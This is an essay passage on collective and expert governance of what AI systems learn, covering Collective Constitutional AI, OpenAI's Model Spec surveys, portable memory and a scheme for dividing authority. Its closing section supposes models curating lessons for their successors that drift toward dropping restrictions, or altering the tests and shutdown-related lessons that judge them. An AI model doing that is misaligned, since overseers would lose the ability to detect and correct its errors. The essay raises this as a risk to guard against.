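The people who supplied the material can argue that the lesson would not exist without them. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, to AI. They agree with critics that people who share their location or write online reviews often don't realise that this is valuable to AI developers, and typically get neither pay nor influence in return. They want contributors to decide together which kinds of data a system may use, as well as each deciding about their own. But supplying material doesn't make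 someone a good judge of the result. A support worker skilled at talking customers into half a refund would be a poor choice to rule on the lawyer note. Contributors therefore have a stronger claim to decide whether and on what terms a company uses their material than to decide which lessons it draws.

A lesson can also affect people who never used the system. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, mention that Waymo published safety reports when it tested driverless cars in Phoenix, but residents complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. Dobbe and colleagues argue that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as safe, so developers need channels for dissent during design, training and deployment.

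Establishing who is affected is hard, though. Bachmann and colleagues count the public at large among the possible stakeholders, but leave open how to identify them and how much weight each should get. If all of them had to agree, one person could block any lesson. A right to object avoids this problem because it doesn't require a complete list of names. Magna Carta, Kun's historical example, worked this way. The barons were to elect 25 barons, and anyone the king had wronged could take the complaint to four of the 25, who then had to demand redress. A consumer group could play the same role for the retailer's shoppers if it could read the stored lessons.

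Experts have the best claim when a lesson can be true or false. A payments engineer can check what Stripe sends back, and a lawyer can establish what a shopper was owed. But people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a system is safe. Dobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union found that it wrongly matched some members of Congress to arrest photos, and that 40% of these members were people of colour. Amazon's researchers replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for high-risk tasks. Experts can measure how many false matches each threshold produces, but that doesn't settle how much risk an innocent person should have to bear. Kun cites research showing that AI practitioners' priorities can differ from the general population's. *Chain of Alignment*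 (2024) proposes combining the public's will with experts' knowledge. The public could, for instance, set the aim and leave experts to check whether a lesson serves it.

The public has a stronger claim to decide what an AI system keeps when the lesson will affect more people. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a few developers set most of the values in AI models, and that the public has little opportunity to contribute. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the two organisations' joint experiment used a kind of majority rule, so the principles that most participants chose would also govern everyone else. How serious this problem is depends on how the organisers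 count the votes.

### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

The experiment used Constitutional AI, the method of training a model on a written list of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who reflected the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.
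2. On a modified version of Polis, an online discussion platform, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
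5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one Anthropic's.

With two groups, the score is

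score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The cut-off was 0.723, so no statement could pass with less than about 72% support in either group. Under this rule, a statement can fail despite having more overall support than one that passes. Group A contained nearly two thirds of the participants, so if all of group A and 70% of group B agreed with a statement, it would have 89% support overall but score 0.70 and fail. A statement with 86% support in each group would score 0.74 and pass.

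The rule protects the two groups that the software found, but not smaller ones. Suppose one participant in ten has a disability, and all the disabled participants reject a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. The public constitution did focus more on disabled people than Anthropic's did, but the rule didn't guarantee this.

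The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas. The public one emphasized objectivity more, and the model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored almost the same in language (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

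The public model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. People may want a chatbot to stay neutral even if they have strong views themselves, so this need not be a failure. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate this for specific principles.

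The participants chose general principles rather than individual lessons, and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" doesn't settle whether the retailer's agent may keep the lawyer note. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to do that. They would probably have removed "The AI should forget what I tell it after a month" for the same reason. The vote also didn't bind Anthropic, which could keep training its Claude models on its own list of principles.

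### OpenAI's survey on its rules for models

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive matters, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement with the Spec itself could be lower, because the model had been trained on data about human preferences and may partly have predicted what people like. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

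OpenAI turned some disagreements into proposed changes, which its staff reviewed. The company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside, without asking participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It had a reason to keep the final say, because participants judged single replies, while OpenAI also had to consider whether a permissive rule might allow mass political manipulation.

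But business reasons can also decide such questions. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotica feature in October 2025, when people were reportedly spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from it, after technical problems in testing and a shift towards business customers.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to individual lessons. It contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for replies to 986 particular prompts. For a question about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which favours the dominant views. In tests on new replies, people preferred the reply that scored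 higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI released the criteria as research data, not as its own position, so it has no obligation to follow them.

### Where collective decisions can enter

Few people would want to vote on thousands of lessons. Bachmann and colleagues expect people to have preferences about a dataset's overall make-up rather than single items, and they think complex votes are infeasible while a system is running. They propose making collective decisions earlier, such as whether to build the system, which data to collect, what to optimise and when the system is good enough to release.

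At the retailer, shoppers and staff could decide which kinds of information the agent must never store and what share of its stored cases should come from complaints that ended in an appeal. They could also set the error rate at which the retailer must withdraw a lesson. Taking the median of the numbers they propose would limit the influence of extreme answers. If five people propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, the median is 3%, while the average is about 10%.

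Bachmann and colleagues also suggest ways to test how a system treats the preferences people give it. Under the participation condition, stating a preference must never leave a person worse off:

f(X, all preferences) ⪰ᵢ f(X, all preferences except person i's)

Here X is the request, f gives the system's response, and ⪰ᵢ means that person i likes the first response at least as much as the second. If a shopper mentions wanting to settle quickly and the agent therefore offers half, the agent fails the test. AI systems are too unpredictable to guarantee that this never happens, but the retailer could count how often it does.

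The framework gives shoppers no power to enforce the result. Bachmann and colleagues leave the company out of their list of stakeholders because it ultimately decides how the system works. They also leave monitoring after release to wider governance, although that is when an agent picks up lessons like the lawyer note. The retailer would therefore have to repeat the votes, or give someone continuing authority to apply the results.

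### Leaving with one's memories

Users who have no say in a system may be able to leave it, but they are less likely to leave if a new provider would know nothing about them. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes a portable memory that the user owns and different services can read with permission. It came out of a March 2026 workshop with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

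In one example, a student called Alice switches mathematics apps. She lets the new app read only her mathematics results and learning preferences. A control layer checks each request, releases only what the task needs and logs who read what. The design also separates what Alice has stated from what a model has inferred about her, so she can see and correct the inferences.

The companies best placed to build such detailed memories also gain most from keeping users locked in. Earlier systems that let people store their own data struggled, partly because users had to host them. The workshop did not settle how a user's withdrawal of consent would reach every service that had already read an entry. Anthropic lets customers of Claude Managed Agents export memory files, which makes it easier for the customer organisation to leave but doesn't help the people the files describe to do so.

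Portable memory does little about lessons that reach other people. A shopper who left the retailer could take the note about their own complaint, but the lawyer note would stay and affect the next shopper. If the lesson is stored in the model's weights, there is no separate entry to take or remove. People who never chose the service, such as those whose partners uploaded their chats to Science of Love, have no account to close.

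### Dividing authority by scope, stakes and step

None of the five claims justifies control over every lesson. Dividing authority by how widely a lesson is used would let users decide about their own notes, organisations about shared notes, and an outside body about lessons that reach everyone. Since a lesson's use can widen without anyone noticing, any wider use should need its own approval.

The stakes matter as well as the scope, because a private note about an illness can do more harm than a shared note about file formats. But someone has to assess the stakes. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers worried more about tone than flattery, and tone would probably have counted as low stakes. A company also has a reason to classify lessons as low stakes if that lets it skip a review. It would be safer to treat anything about health, money, legal rights or physical safety as high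 stakes by default, and to let the people affected challenge the classification.

| Who the lesson reaches | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| One user | Software decides; the user can correct or delete the lesson | The user approves it first |
| An organisation's staff or customers | Software decides within set limits; the organisation can undo it | A named person approves it, those affected can object, and someone outside the organisation hears appeals |
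| Everyone who uses a model | The provider decides and publishes its tests | An outside body approves limits in advance, based on principles the public helped to choose |

Different people can also hold authority at different steps. For the lawyer note, shoppers would have a say in what the agent records, a lawyer would establish what the shoppers were owed, and the compliance officer would approve or reject the note and be accountable for that decision. A consumer group could then demand a revision.

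The weakness of this arrangement is that early choices limit later ones. OpenAI selected the prompts before anyone ranked a reply, and the organisers of the American experiment removed statements they considered out of scope. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people should also decide democratically how much weight each group gets at each step, for instance through a council with expert advisers. Otherwise, the company could consult everyone and still control the outcome by choosing the questions.

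### Models that select lessons for their successors

Models already do some of the selecting. In a dream, Claude reorganises a memory store that later sessions may read, and the customer can run those sessions on a newer model. In a similar procedure that OpenAI tried with its Model Spec, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. Changes to the Spec can influence how OpenAI trains later models.

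The main argument for automation is scale. OpenAI's method required hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than its staff could have checked by hand. But the results could vary with the model that did the ranking. The researcher-led procedure also showed that participants would want a reply to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated procedure failed to show. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find those parts harder to interpret.

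A model's selections could also drift, much as Fibresolve could lose accuracy over several updates. Suppose each round of curation drops 5% of the lessons that restrict what agents may do, perhaps because restrictions seem to lower the success rate. After ten rounds, about 60% of those lessons would remain (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The FDA's advice to compare each version with the original applies here, so customers who use Anthropic's dreams should keep the original store for comparison.

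It is reasonable to let a model sort, merge and propose lessons for its successors if people keep the originals and approve the high-stakes lessons. But people should themselves write the tests used to judge a model's selections and the lessons about how people monitor, correct and shut down models. If a model could change these tests or lessons, one mistake could make its later mistakes harder to detect.
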